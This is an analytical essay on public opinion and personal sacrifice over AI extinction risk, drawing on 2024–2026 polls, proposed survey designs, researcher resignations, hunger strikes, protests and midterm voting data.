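None of the options in the table mentions extinction, so people may have chosen caution for other reasons. In the Associated Press poll of October 2026, about eight in ten Americans called it highly important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many wanted the government to protect workers, according to the Los Angeles Times. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) describes a test of campaign messages on 1,063 people. Messages about jobs and children had the most potential to mobilize them, and messages about existential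 risk came last in every demographic group. Much of the support for slowing AI down may therefore come from people who want to protect their jobs or their children.

### Letting China take the lead

Of these pollsters, only Public First found more people choosing speed than caution, with 22% undecided. Its cautious option meant letting China get ahead. One man who chose speed wrote that he didn't "want China ahead in anything". Another, a Republican in his late fifties or early sixties, chose caution because he thought "we can deal with China better than the threat of AI amok".

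Mentioning China is not enough to make people choose speed. The AI Policy Institute also mentioned China in a poll about a month later, and respondents chose caution by more than two to one. But in the cautious option, the United States used its lead to restrain everyone, so respondents could choose safety without letting China win. The Institute wants the public to be cautious and may have worded the option to appeal to respondents. The comparison still suggests that Americans object less to slowing down than to falling behind.

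Gallup's results point the same way. While 80% wanted to keep safety rules at the expense of speed, 79% said it was important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries. If everyone answered both questions, at least 59% wanted both:

80% + 79% − 100% = 59%

These people could have chosen either option in the Public First poll, depending on which they wanted more.

Americans may have become more willing to fall behind in AI since 2024. In the Associated Press poll, slightly fewer than half called competing with China highly important, while eight in ten said the same of human control. But respondents rated each goal separately, so they didn't have to choose between them. Reuters/Ipsos did ask people to choose between safety and staying ahead of the world, but didn't tell them that choosing safety would put another country in front. Repeating Public First's wording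 would show whether opinion has changed.

The United States would give up its lead under the agreement that Scher and colleagues propose, but China would have to stop too. The AI Policy Institute's question is the closest in the table to that arrangement, and half of voters chose the cautious option.

### Slowing, pausing and stopping

In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 55% said slowing AI development would be a good thing and 13% said it would be a bad thing. Slowing down is a more definite proposal than putting safety ahead of staying in the lead, and fewer people supported it. Fewer opposed it too, because about a third were unsure or didn't answer. Supporters outnumbered opponents by about four to one, compared with about three to one on safety and leadership.

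CBS News found in September 2026 that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. They were also optimistic about scientific advances from AI, some of which a complete stop would prevent. In the Politico poll that month, 48% favoured a pause, which falls between slowing and stopping.

The Future of Life Institute, the non-profit behind the 2023 letter that called for a pause, published a more detailed survey of 2,000 American adults, conducted from 29 September to 5 October 2025. Respondents first read descriptions of "superhuman AI" and of the dispute over whether to build it. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) reports that 30% thought nobody should ever develop it, and 34% would allow it only after developers had confirmed that it was safe and controllable. Another 16% wanted companies to develop it through their normal business processes or as quickly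 as possible.

The 30% who would give up superhuman AI for good agree with the permanent ban in Sanders and Casar's bill. The 34% are closer to Scher and colleagues, who would lift their halt once certain conditions were met. Together, the two groups make up the 64% who oppose building superhuman AI under present conditions.

Among the same respondents, 58% said ending disease, ageing and death was a good reason to develop superhuman AI, and 59% said competing with other countries was one. The possible extinction of humanity was a good reason not to develop it, according to 66%. Respondents judged each reason separately, so the survey doesn't show how many would give up the end of disease to avoid a given chance of extinction.

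Just under two-thirds supported an immediate pause until developers had proved that advanced AI was safe. Even more supported regulating it like software, so at least a quarter of respondents must have supported both. These policies are hard to combine, since companies don't have to prove that ordinary software is safe before they develop it. Some respondents probably approved of anything that sounded responsible.

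### Taxes and research bans

The questions in the Public First poll come closest to covering sacrifices that people would notice. Dupont and colleagues let respondents say whether a policy should happen now, might be necessary later, or was a bad idea.

| Policy | Should happen now | Bad idea |
|---|---|---|
| Legal liability for AI companies | 64% | |
| An intergovernmental organization to monitor AI safety | 59% | |
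| Stronger unemployment insurance and similar help for workers | 56% | |
| Keeping track of data centres and advanced chips | 53% | |
| A new tax on the use of AI models | 24% | 32% |
| More government funding of AI research | 22% | 34% |
| A ban on new research into AI | 22% | 35% |

Two parts of Scher and colleagues' plan resemble items on this list. Most people wanted the government to track chips, which would require no direct sacrifice from them, but only 22% wanted an immediate research ban. Scher and colleagues' ban would restrict far less research than the question suggested, so more people might accept it.

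People may be reacting to the mention of a cost more than to the cost itself, rather than simply supporting rules for companies and opposing costs to themselves. Unemployment insurance also costs taxpayers money, but 56% wanted more of it immediately when asked a question that didn't mention taxes. Very few respondents would have paid much tax on AI use, because only 13% of Americans regularly used a chatbot then.

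These figures also don't measure what people would pay for safety. Respondents had no reason to think the tax would make extinction less likely, and they may have disliked it simply because it was a tax. About half of the public were open to each unpopular policy at some point. In the same poll, 22% thought superintelligence had a more than 10% chance of causing extinction within 100 years, and 22% wanted the research ban, but these weren't necessarily the same people.

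No representative survey seems to have asked people what they would personally give up to reduce the risk of extinction from AI by a stated amount. Researchers could ask whether people would give up a share of their income, make a donation, stop using AI tools at work or accept a risk to their own lives. Polls about how fast AI should be developed don't measure this, because someone who doesn't expect to benefit from AI can support a delay without giving anything up.

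### How bad people think extinction would be

What people would give up to prevent extinction also depends on how bad they think it is. *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (Schubert, Caviola and Faber, 2019) reports a survey of 183 Americans, 78% of whom called extinction from any cause bad. Respondents also compared funding for work against extinction with funding for education, health care and social security. Their average answer was 5.43 on a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 meant that both were equally important and higher numbers favoured preventing extinction.

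Schubert and colleagues tested whether the public shares Parfit's view of extinction. They asked people to rank three outcomes from best to worst: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of humanity, and one that kills 100%. Most people ranked them in that order. The researchers then asked those people whether the difference was greater between the first and second outcomes or between the second and third. Choosing the difference between the second and third, as Parfit would, means finding extinction uniquely bad.

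Other participants answered altered versions of the question. In one, the victims were zebras, and in another, the catastrophe left people unable to have children instead of killing them. In a third, participants read a reminder that humanity could have a long future if it survived, and in a fourth, they were told that this future would be better than today in every way.

| Version of the question | British adults | American adults | Oxford students |
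|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 23% | 19% | 37% |
| Zebras instead of people | 44% | 35% | |
| Infertility instead of death | 47% | 29% | |
| Reminder of the long-term future | 50% | 39% | |
| A long and much better future | 77% | 67% | 77% |

The figures show the share of people who found extinction uniquely bad, among those who ranked the outcomes as expected. Only the increase for infertility among Americans was small enough to be due to chance. Schubert and colleagues conclude that people usually focus on the immediate deaths, and think more about the lost future when the victims arouse less sympathy or someone reminds them of that future. People devoted to reducing existential risk consistently found extinction uniquely bad without prompting.

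Campaigners may therefore be asking the public to pay for something most people don't think about. Someone who gives the usual answer would pay nearly as much to prevent a disaster that killed 80% of humanity as to prevent extinction. Jones may be reasoning similarly when he values only the lives of people already alive.

The prospect of a better future makes extinction seem much worse, but it could also weaken the case for halting AI. Many people who expect such a future expect AI to create it, so for them, halting AI would mean giving that future up.

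*Beliefs about the end of humanity* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2024) reports five studies of how people rank the prevention of extinction, with 2,147 participants in the United States and China. The participants considered it a priority for society and thought it deserved far more resources. But the subtitle of an earlier version, *How important is the end of humanity?* (2024), includes the qualification "not above all other societal issues". Schubert and colleagues' respondents had seemed to put preventing extinction above health care and education, but the group was small and only one question compared it with those areas of government.

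The peer-reviewed version of *Beliefs about the end of humanity* gives Americans' median estimate of the chance of extinction from any cause this century as 5%. If a life is valued at $10 million, removing a 5% risk of death is worth $500,000 per person. That is more than most people could ever pay, and it would make preventing extinction a higher priority than almost everything else a government does. The participants evidently did not reason this way. They may not have meant 5% literally, or may have doubted that spending would lower the risk.

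### Asking people for a price

One website asks visitors to vote on whether to build a superintelligence that has a 90% chance of creating a utopia and a 10% chance of killing everyone. In the utopia, there is no disease, people live as long as they want, and everyone is richer than the richest person today. In the scenario, developers build it only if a majority votes yes. The question describes both the risk and what people would give up to avoid it more clearly than most polls do. But visitors choose whether to take part, so the results can't be generalized to the public, and voters have no option to wait while researchers lower the 10% risk.

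People who fully believe the 10% estimate could vote either way. Taking the risk is an excellent bet by the life-expectancy calculation in Bostrom's simplest model, but Growiec and Prettner's planner would refuse it if extra wealth quickly lost its value. So a yes vote is not evidence that someone doubts the danger.

A sound survey would state a payment and the reduction in risk it would buy. For example, a pollster could describe a programme that lowers the chance of AI killing everyone in the next 20 years from 5% to 4%, and ask people whether they would vote for it if every adult had to pay $300 more in tax each year. Other randomly chosen respondents would see a different tax, from perhaps $30 to $10,000. Support should fall as the tax rises, and the tax at which half say yes is the median willingness to pay. Asking about a vote matters because nobody would have to pay unless everyone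 else did too.

Suppose the median answer is $300 a year. Over 20 years that is $6,000 for a one-point fall in the risk, which implies a value per statistical life of

$6,000 ÷ 0.01 = $600,000

This is about a seventeenth of the $10 million that Jones uses. Respondents might have doubted the 5% figure, doubted that the programme would work, or been unable to afford more. The pollster should therefore ask what they believed, and what they would pay for the same reduction in their chance of dying in a car crash.

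The survey also needs to check whether people would pay more for a larger reduction in risk. Half the sample, again chosen at random, could see a programme that lowers the risk from 5% to 3%. Removing twice as much risk should be worth about twice as much to them, at least while the tax is small compared with their income. If both halves would pay $300, they are probably expressing general support for safety, and dividing their answers by the risk reduction would give a meaningless value per life.

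The pollster should also test for the format effect that Karger and colleagues found. Some respondents could see the risk written as "1 in 20", beside the odds of being killed by lightning. Others could say how much they would pay for a programme to prevent a disaster that would kill 80% of humanity. If that is almost as much as people would pay to prevent extinction, the result would support Schubert and colleagues' finding.

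Some of the largest sacrifices aren't financial. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) includes a survey question on whether a country should work with others to solve global problems "even if this reduces" its national sovereignty, as any treaty with foreign inspectors would. Pollsters could ask about medicine in the same way, stating how many years new treatments would be delayed. ORI's *The End of the World*, a research proposal on public views of extinction, would ask about the other global problems that would get less attention.

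People can still promise money they would never hand over. Researchers could test this by giving each respondent $20 and letting them keep it or donate some of it to a group that works on AI safety. A small donation would be hard to interpret, since nobody can expect $20 to change the chance of extinction. But if people who voted for a $300 tax donated no more than people who voted against it, the votes for the tax would be poor evidence that those people were willing to pay it.

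## What people have given up

A few people have already risked or given up far more than $20 because they fear what AI might do. Their expected losses matter as much as their actual ones, because they chose before they knew the outcome.

### Money and careers

Daniel Kokotajlo worked on governance at OpenAI for two years and resigned in April 2024 because he had lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly as it tried to build AI more capable than people. When he left, he had to either sign a promise never to criticize OpenAI or lose shares he had already earned, and he refused to sign. TIME's *Daniel Kokotajlo* (2024) puts the shares at about $2 million, and Kokotajlo estimated that they made up at least 85% of his family's wealth. He said he and his wife had thought hard about it and decided his freedom to speak up was worth more.

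He kept his shares in the end. That May, Vox published OpenAI's exit documents (reposted by North County Cruisers). The company had given some departing employees seven days to sign, and it warned one who resisted signing that he might be unable to sell his shares. Sam Altman said that OpenAI had never enforced the clause allowing it to cancel shares and that he had not known about it (Getahun, *Sam Altman addresses 'potential equity cancellation' in OpenAI exit agreements*). Vox found his signature on company papers that gave OpenAI this power. Within days OpenAI promised never to take back anyone's vested shares, and it released former employees from their promise not to criticize the company unless it had made the same promise to them.

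Kokotajlo's choice is still strong evidence of sincerity, because he made it when he had good reason to think he had lost the money. Vox reports that most former employees gave in and signed. Some of them may have been just as afraid of AI but had nothing they wanted to say in public.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, whom OpenAI fired in 2024, says he turned down shares worth nearly $1 million because he would have had to sign the exit documents to get them. But the dispute he describes was mostly about protecting the company's secrets from foreign spies, so his refusal is weaker evidence that he feared extinction.

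Jacob Coxon lost his shares in Anthropic, though nobody has published what they would have been worth. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reports that he resigned after four months, and that employees must stay for six before they own any stock. Two more months would have taken him to early November, shortly before the company's shares went on sale to the public. He still owns shares in OpenAI, his previous employer. The headline of Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) says he worked at Anthropic for three years, but that was his total at both companies. Someone who had spent three years at Anthropic would have left with a good deal of stock.

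Coxon told Mills he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but he was worried about what the pressure to race would do later. Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'* reports that Anthropic had recently said it was taking steps to put safety ahead of speed where the two conflict. International Business Times Australia's *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits* quotes Coxon as thinking "I can't be part of this anymore," when at first he meant only to leave. Because he gave up the money over a prediction, his case is more relevant to extinction than a resignation over past misconduct would be.

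For most people who leave, the largest loss is future pay. OpenAI's stock awards averaged $1.5 million per employee in 2025, according to Fortune (2026). At that rate, someone who left three years early would forgo $4.5 million in stock, more than twice what Kokotajlo risked. The real loss depends on what the person does next. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, partly because of disagreements about safety, and became extremely rich. Mills notes that other researchers who resigned over safety had worked for years and had presumably received their shares.

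### Whether worried people should stay

A common criticism of these resignations is that they leave AI development to people who worry less. By August 2024, nearly half of the OpenAI staff who had focused on the long-term risks of very powerful AI had left within several months, according to Kokotajlo's count in *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024). Such departures leave a company with fewer people who can spot a danger or argue for a delay, and it may not hire anyone as concerned to replace them.

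Concerned employees may have little influence to lose by leaving. Kokotajlo said he had urged Altman to "pivot to safety", and that Altman claimed to agree but little changed. Former employees can also say things in public that might get current ones fired. Coxon's posts drew more than 115 million views within about a day. But Evan Hubinger has kept his job at Anthropic while warning of extinction in equally blunt terms, and OpenAI's exit documents show that a company can try to silence employees who leave.

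The criticism also fits some jobs much better than others. Kokotajlo worked on governance, where a worried person is presumably useful. Coxon worked on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model, and his job was to make models more capable. If he was good at it, his departure might slow Anthropic down slightly. He also didn't ask every researcher to follow him. In posts reproduced in NDTV's *'AI Could Kill Us All By Decade-End'*, he urged people still at the companies to "take this moment to call for different conditions".

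More than 1,000 researchers at leading AI companies signed a letter in 2026 warning of a "real risk" that AI's abilities could outrun people's ability to understand or control it, according to International Business Times UK's *'Regain Your Humanity'*. Signing carried some risk to their careers, but it was a much smaller sacrifice than resigning. Far fewer have publicly resigned over such fears. Nobody knows how many left quietly or turned down a job offer from one of these companies.

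### Health and liberty

On 1 September 2025 Guido Reichstadter, a 45-year-old activist, began a hunger strike outside Anthropic's headquarters in San Francisco. He ended it after 30 days (Morgan, 2026, *Inside the AI resistance*). "We are in an emergency," he wrote in a post quoted by The San Francisco Standard (2025). "Let us act as if this emergency is real." He told Futurism (*Defiance AI-o*) that he wanted Dario Amodei either to stop the work or to explain it to him in person. Michaël Trazzi, a former AI researcher, began a hunger strike outside Google DeepMind's London office a few days after Reichstadter started his, and ended it first. Neither company responded.

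In 2022, before his AI protest, Reichstadter went on a two-week hunger strike over climate change and spent 28 hours on top of a bridge in Washington, D.C., after the Supreme Court ended the constitutional right to abortion. His AI protest may therefore partly reflect a general willingness to suffer for a cause. But he fasted more than twice as long over AI as over the climate, which is some evidence that his concern about AI is sincere.

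A protester who uses the name Elliot Callender began another hunger strike outside Anthropic in November 2026. He wants the company to stop using AI to improve AI, and a second person joined him on the second day. Davis reports in *A Hunger Strike Against Self-Improving AI* that Callender also wants Anthropic to spend at least 80% of its cash and revenue on lobbying for a treaty, and to put a message on its products headed "AI might kill everyone". Callender said he would stop if, among other conditions, his health declined past limits he had set or he found a better use of his time. He told Tom's Hardware (*Activists enter third day of hunger strike outside Anthropic's San Francisco HQ*) that it would be bad press for Anthropic if he had to go beyond 40 days. So he was weighing what the strike might achieve against the harm to himself, much as an economist would expect of someone who took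 the risk seriously.

Wynd Kaufmyn, a 69-year-old retired teacher, gave up her liberty for a week. In February 2025 she and other members of the group Stop AI chained shut the doors of OpenAI's offices. They refused a police offer to let them continue protesting from the pavement. She argued in court that the danger from AI had made her actions necessary, and Stuart Russell, a prominent AI researcher at Berkeley, testified for her. The jury rejected the argument and convicted her of offences including trespass and unlawful assembly. She began a seven-day sentence on 14 August 2026, and said she was willing to go to prison to "sound the alarm". International Business Times UK reports that she is thought to be the first person jailed for a protest against AI.

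Kaufmyn had already served short jail terms for protests about nuclear disarmament and international conflicts, according to NDTV's *First AI Protester Sent To Jail*. She may therefore fear jail less than someone who has never been. Still, she has now accepted jail over AI as well as nuclear weapons, which is a greater personal sacrifice than signing the 2023 statement that put the two dangers side by side.

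Most campaigners don't break the law, and PauseAI forbids its members to take illegal direct action. In late 2025 a Stop AI leader said one of the group's co-founders had punched him in a dispute about the organization. Stop AI expelled the co-founder. When he disappeared, the group alerted OpenAI and the police, fearing an attack that did not happen.

### Marches, members and donations

Far more people have spent an afternoon at a protest. About 300 marched in London in February 2026. In March nearly 200 walked between the San Francisco offices of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI, and Trazzi, who organized the march, called it the biggest AI safety protest in American history, according to Futurism's *Protestors Outside Anthropic Warn of AI That Keeps Improving Itself*. In July about 400 protested in San Francisco. Their organizers wanted the head of every major AI company to promise to pause if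 all the others credibly did the same.

Financial Express' *'Stop AI Race'* (2026) reports that the July marchers also complained about rising rents, lost jobs and damage to the environment, so not all of them came because they feared extinction. At most four hundred people did, and the true number is probably a good deal lower.

Formosa Deportiva's *Pull the plug*, a reposted press report, says that PauseAI's volunteer sign-ups doubled to about 100 a week after the summer's attack on Hugging Face and reached 681 in the week of Coxon's warning. Pull The Plug, a British group that does use direct action, started in January 2026 and has about 300 members. One member, a 28-year-old bartender called Emma, joined after those two events and had never taken direct action before. She filmed while two other members shouted slogans at a technology industry dinner in London. Unlike Reichstadter and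 Kaufmyn, she had no history of protest that could explain her decision, but she risked much less than they did.

These numbers are very small compared with the number of people who tell pollsters they are worried. The table combines poll results from 2024 and 2026 with assumed adult populations of about 54 million in Britain, 6 million in the San Francisco Bay Area and 270 million in the United States. It also relies on the assumption that people in the Bay Area have similar views to other Americans.

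| Act | People | People who report concern | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| London march, February 2026 | 300 | 4.9 million British adults who would name AI as a likely cause of extinction (9%) | 1 in 16,000 |
| San Francisco march, July 2026 | 400 | 1.6 million Bay Area adults who think humanity is likely to go extinct because of AI (27%) | 1 in 4,000 |
| PauseAI sign-ups in the week of Coxon's warning | 681 | 103 million American adults who are "very concerned" about a threat to human survival (38%) | 1 in 150,000 |

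The last ratio overstates American participation, because PauseAI has groups in 17 countries and many of the 681 must have lived outside the United States. Signing up to volunteer also takes only a few minutes, and some people who sign up never do any work.

The other 3,999 people in the Bay Area may still have meant what they said. Some will not have heard about the march, and others may have written to a senator or changed jobs, which no newspaper would report. But the ratios show that a poll is a very poor guide to how many people will turn up.

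Donations are harder to count and to interpret. Pull The Plug's organizers say an anonymous person who works in the AI industry funds it, and technology insiders pay for several other campaigns against rapid AI development. These donors are funding attempts to slow the technology they earn their living from, but how much a donation shows about their concern depends on their wealth. Someone with $100 million who donates $1 million gives up 1% of their wealth, whereas Kokotajlo was prepared to lose 85% of his.

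When Kokotajlo still expected to lose his shares, people on an online forum proposed raising money to repay him, and he told them that his family was fine. One person asked whether he might have done more good by signing the agreement and giving the money away. Another answered that anyone bound not to criticize a leading AI company should be ruled out of senior jobs in AI safety, where Kokotajlo had a good chance of being useful. His group's forecasts have since reached a wide audience, which supports that answer to some extent.

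### Private decisions

Some people say they have changed their plans because they expect AI to end or transform the world. Nate Soares told The Atlantic in 2025 that he doesn't save for retirement because he doesn't expect the world to be around. Alice Blair, who started at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in 2023, told Forbes she was afraid AI would kill her before she could graduate. She left and went to work for the Center for AI Safety. These anecdotes are about people in or near the field of AI safety and don't show how many others have done the same.

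Soares's decision to stop saving is good evidence that he believes his prediction, but it isn't a sacrifice to prevent extinction, since he has more to spend now and suffers only if he is wrong and grows old. His career is better evidence of such a sacrifice. A person who expected AI to make everyone rich would have as much reason to stop saving. Blair gave up something she valued, at least for a time, and used the time to work on the problem. But students also leave university to join AI companies before the best opportunities disappear, so a rise in dropouts would not by itself be a sign of fear.

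Decisions that had other causes can easily be misattributed to the belief that superintelligence could cause human extinction. KALW's *Finding faith in the fight against artificial super intelligence* (2026) reports that Matthew Hall, who leads Stop AI, gave up his job and began living on the street during a spiritual crisis, to escape what he saw as a bankrupt system. He joined Stop AI later, after a priest advised him to find a community.

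## Why concern seldom leads to sacrifice

Most people who tell pollsters they fear extinction from AI have never marched, donated or resigned over it, and few rank AI among their main concerns. In The Argument's poll of registered voters in early summer 2026, 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% ranked AI in their top two issues. Jain reports that 25% thought extinction likely and left AI out of their top two.

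By subtraction, about 2% of voters both thought extinction likely and put AI in their top two. So about 7% of voters who thought extinction likely put AI in their top two (2 out of 27), compared with about 5% of other voters (4 out of 73). Rounding could move either percentage by a point or two, but voters who expected extinction were hardly more likely than others to rank AI highly. About two-thirds of those who ranked it highly did not expect extinction, so they presumably had other concerns, such as jobs.

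Voters could name only two issues and may care about many more, so the poll's headline goes too far in saying that the 25% "don't care". Their answers are still puzzling, because someone who thinks something will probably kill everyone would normally name it as one of the two biggest issues, and telling a pollster so requires no sacrifice.

### AI in the 2026 midterms

The share of voters who call AI important depends heavily on how pollsters ask. Echelon Insights' *June 2026 Omnibus Topline* (2026) found that 4% of 1,012 likely voters named AI as the biggest or second biggest issue facing the country. Puck's *July 2026 Voter Omnibus Topline* (2026) found the same share for AI, while 45% named the cost of living. Pew Research Center's *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters* (2026) found that 44% of voters called AI "very important" to their vote. Pew's respondents rated 16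 issues separately, so they didn't have to choose between AI and other issues, and AI still ranked eleventh.

AI scored lowest when people were asked what decided their vote. *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI* (Cato Institute, 2026) cites an October New York Times/Siena poll in which less than 1% chose AI and data centres as the most important issue in their vote for Congress. *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* (Mills, 2026) reports that after the election the Republican pollster Brent Buchanan put AI at the bottom of his own list, with 1%. But *Voters fiercely reject data centers* (Nazzaro and Frazin) reports an NBC News exit poll in which more than half of voters called data centres at least a major factor.

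| Poll | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The Argument, reported by Jain | One of the voter's two top issues | 6% |
| Echelon Insights, June | Biggest or second biggest issue facing the country | 4% |
| Puck, July | The same question | 4% |
| Pew Research Center, published in October | "Very important" to the midterm vote, each issue rated separately | 44% |
| New York Times/Siena, October, reported by Cato Institute | Most important issue in the vote for Congress (AI and data centres) | Under 1% |
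| Cygnal, after the election, reported by Mills | What drove the vote | 1% |
| NBC News exit poll, reported by Nazzaro and Frazin | Importance of data centres to the vote for Congress | 23% "crucial", 33% "major" |

These results are compatible because a voter can have several major reasons for choosing a candidate but only one main reason. For most people, the main reason was the economy or the state of democracy. In the AP Voter Poll of about 80,000 people, roughly half called government corruption "crucial" to their vote, and roughly half said the same of the cost of living. Fewer called AI data centres crucial (Boston 25 News, *How key demographic groups voted in the 2026 midterms*, 2026).

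Mills reports that opponents of data centres won 40 of the 41 local contests in which data centres were on the ballot. But people can oppose a data centre for reasons unrelated to extinction. Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026) describes an August survey of 1,000 adults, who explained their views in their own words. Respondents mentioned the environment in 28% of answers, quality of life in 15% and utility bills in 10%. They expressed a broad distrust of AI and its industry in 13%, and the one respondent quoted from this group wanted AI to be "proven safe" before anyone deploys it on a massive scale. Some of these people may fear extinction, but the survey gives no sign that many do.

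AI therefore mattered in the midterms mainly as a local construction issue. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) cites an earlier poll in which more people expected data centres to help local tax revenue than to hurt it. Many voters were thus willing to make a small financial sacrifice because of AI, at least when the harm was local.

### A lightly held belief

Perhaps people who tell pollsters that extinction is "likely" have not thought much about it. A belief formed while answering a poll would probably not change how they vote or spend.

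*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) measured how much an hour of argument changed people's views. On 11 March 2026, Soares gave a 13-minute talk at Harvard based on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, then questioned him and raised counterarguments for about 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions for another 13. Before and after the event, attendees chose one of seven ranges, such as 40–60%, to estimate the chance that AI causes extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment if companies carry on largely unimpeded.

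Among the 89 people who answered both times, the median rose from the range centred on 50% to the one centred on 70%. Most individuals did not move at all:

| Familiarity with the arguments before the event | People | Estimate rose | Estimate fell | Average change, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
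| "Expert" | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |
| Everyone | 89 | 33% | 7% | +6 |

The total includes one person who had never heard of the arguments. The 20-point jump in the median exaggerates the change, because the median can only move from one range to the next. The average rose from 50.5% to 56.9%.

The people least familiar with the topic changed their estimates most, and none of the ten self-described experts became more worried. This fits the idea that newcomers hold their views lightly, but ten is a small sample, and the 20% of experts whose estimates fell were two people. The newcomers may also have learned something from the new arguments, which would be a good reason to change their minds. Asking them again three months later, after the effect of the evening had worn off, would have been a better test.

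The audience was also very unlike the public. Before Soares spoke, 93% agreed with the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement, compared with about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in a 2024 survey. Kestin and Soares acknowledge that people chose to attend an event with a provocative title, and that some may have felt pressure to give higher answers afterwards. Soares was studying the effect of his own talk, and no comparison group heard a different one. The survey shows that some interested people's estimates can change in an hour, but it can't show how firmly the 27% in The Argument's poll hold theirs.

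Films are another possible source of weak beliefs. Agar and Vilaça (2025), in *On Artificial Superintelligence and the Problem of Charismatic Extinction Threats*, argue that superintelligence has "charisma", meaning that people treat it as having almost supernatural powers. Their main example is Skynet, the AI that tries to exterminate humanity in the *Terminator* films. They distinguish worry that grows because of new evidence from worry that grows for other reasons. For example, a scientific paper about a fungus that had begun to infect mice would be evidence that it might one day threaten people, while a well-acted television series about the same fungus might frighten many more people without adding any evidence.

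The distinction is useful, but it doesn't settle how worried anyone should be about AI. Agar and Vilaça say they don't analyze how likely an unfriendly superintelligence is. A danger can feature in a bad film and still be real, as pandemics did before Covid-19. The polls give little support to their fear that Skynet draws attention away from climate change. In Puck's July poll, 6% named the environment and climate change as one of the two biggest issues, slightly more than named AI. Films may have made extinction by AI easy to imagine without making it seem like a political issue.

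The most direct test of whether people hold the belief lightly would be to interview them twice, a month apart. If many of those who said "likely" switched to "unlikely" when nothing relevant had happened, their first answers meant little. Researchers could also offer people $1,000 now in exchange for $1,500 in ten years if the world is still there. Someone who sees a 50% chance that everyone will be dead by then should gladly accept, since on average she expects to repay only $750. This test works even for people who are selfish or think that nothing can be done about AI. If people who say extinction is likely turned down the offer as often as everyone else, that would be good evidence that they don't expect extinction in the way they expect winter to come.

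Doing nothing would then be consistent with what these people really think, and so not irrational. They could still be making a mistake by not looking into the danger. An evening of reading is a small effort for someone who suspects that it might kill her children, although she may reasonably ask what she could do afterward.

### Nearer harms

People may believe in the danger and still give priority to problems they have now. The political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi of the University of Zurich studied a related question, whether warnings of doom make people forget about AI's present harms. SciTechDaily's *Today’s AI Risks Are Scarier Than Doomsday Predictions, Study Finds* (2025) summarizes their three online experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants saw headlines about AI as a catastrophic risk, while others read about present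 harms such as discrimination and misinformation, or about AI's benefits.

In one study, reading about existential threats made participants more afraid of them, but the participants were still much more worried about present problems, including biased decisions and lost jobs.

The psychologist Elke Weber, whom Agar and Vilaça cite, describes people as having a "finite pool of worry", so that worrying more about one thing should leave less for others. The Zurich experiments count against this version of the idea that nearer harms crowd out distant ones, because people became more afraid of catastrophe without losing interest in bias. But people's money and votes are still limited, and the experiments did not ask anyone to choose between paying to prevent extinction and paying for something else.

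Other evidence suggests that people put the nearer harm first when they have to choose. Ron Theusch, a 58-year-old truck driver in Minnesota, told the Associated Press that his main concern about AI was the loss of jobs, including his own. He could picture self-driving trucks running up and down the motorway day and night. He also mentioned *Terminator*, according to the Los Angeles Times, but said he didn't know where that would end up. In Axios' *Youth poll* (2026), 27% of Americans aged 18 to 34 said they believed that they or someone they know had already lost a job to AI, though research suggests the real share is smaller.

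Jain thinks the danger of extinction stays theoretical for voters as long as they see no effect of AI on their own lives. The Argument's poll offers some support for this, since voters opposed a ban on automation in most industries but not in software engineering and manufacturing, the two most exposed to AI so far. He compares AI to abortion. Polls had shown that ending the constitutional right to abortion would be unpopular, but how badly it would hurt Republicans became clear only after it happened. Voters who must experience a harm before they act could not respond to extinction, so only a smaller disaster could change their minds in time.

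The events of 2026 were a partial test of whether news alone is enough to make AI a leading issue for voters. Blue Rose Research (2026) ranked AI 29th of 39 issues in January, but found that it had risen in importance more than any other over the previous year. The attack on Hugging Face followed in July, and Anthropic's staff gave their warnings in September. Hardly any voters named AI in the polls of October and November, which suggests that these events had not made it a leading issue. The pollsters asked different questions, so a small rise could have gone unnoticed. Nobody was hurt in the attack, so Jain's claim about harm that people can see for themselves remains untested.

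A survey experiment could test whether people do little to prevent extinction because it seems far off. Everyone would be told that the chance of extinction is 5%, but some would be told it would happen in five years and others in fifty. If the delay explains their inaction, the first group should offer to give up much more to prevent it. If both groups offered the same, something else would have to explain why people do so little.

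Preferring the nearer problem is often reasonable. A layoff next month may be close to certain, while extinction may never happen, and people who can't pay the rent have to deal with that first. But distance in time justifies less neglect than one might think. Suppose someone accepts a 5% chance that AI kills everyone twenty years from now. At $10 million for her life, removing that risk would be worth $500,000 to her if the danger were immediate. If she discounts the future by 3% a year, it is still worth

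$500,000 ÷ 1.03²⁰ ≈ $277,000

To bring that down to $1,000, she would need to discount the future by about 36% a year. Some people borrow at such rates because they are desperate for cash, but for a comfortable person with a pension, that rate would be hard to reconcile with saving for old age. Her neglect of extinction would then be irrational by her own standards, unless she doubted the 5% or that her money would help.

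### What one person's act is worth

One person's money usually helps very little. Suppose that spending a Saturday at a protest lowers the chance of human extinction by one in a billion. To someone who values her own life at $10 million, the extra safety is worth

$10,000,000 × 1/1,000,000,000 = $0.01

Yet the same Saturday also makes everyone else slightly safer. With 8.2 billion people alive, the expected number of lives saved is

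8,200,000,000 × 1/1,000,000,000 ≈ 8

So an act that saves about eight lives on average is worth one cent to the person who does it. Economists call this a free-rider problem, because each person gets nearly all the benefit of other people's efforts whether or not she contributes. The problem would exist even if everybody were certain of the danger.

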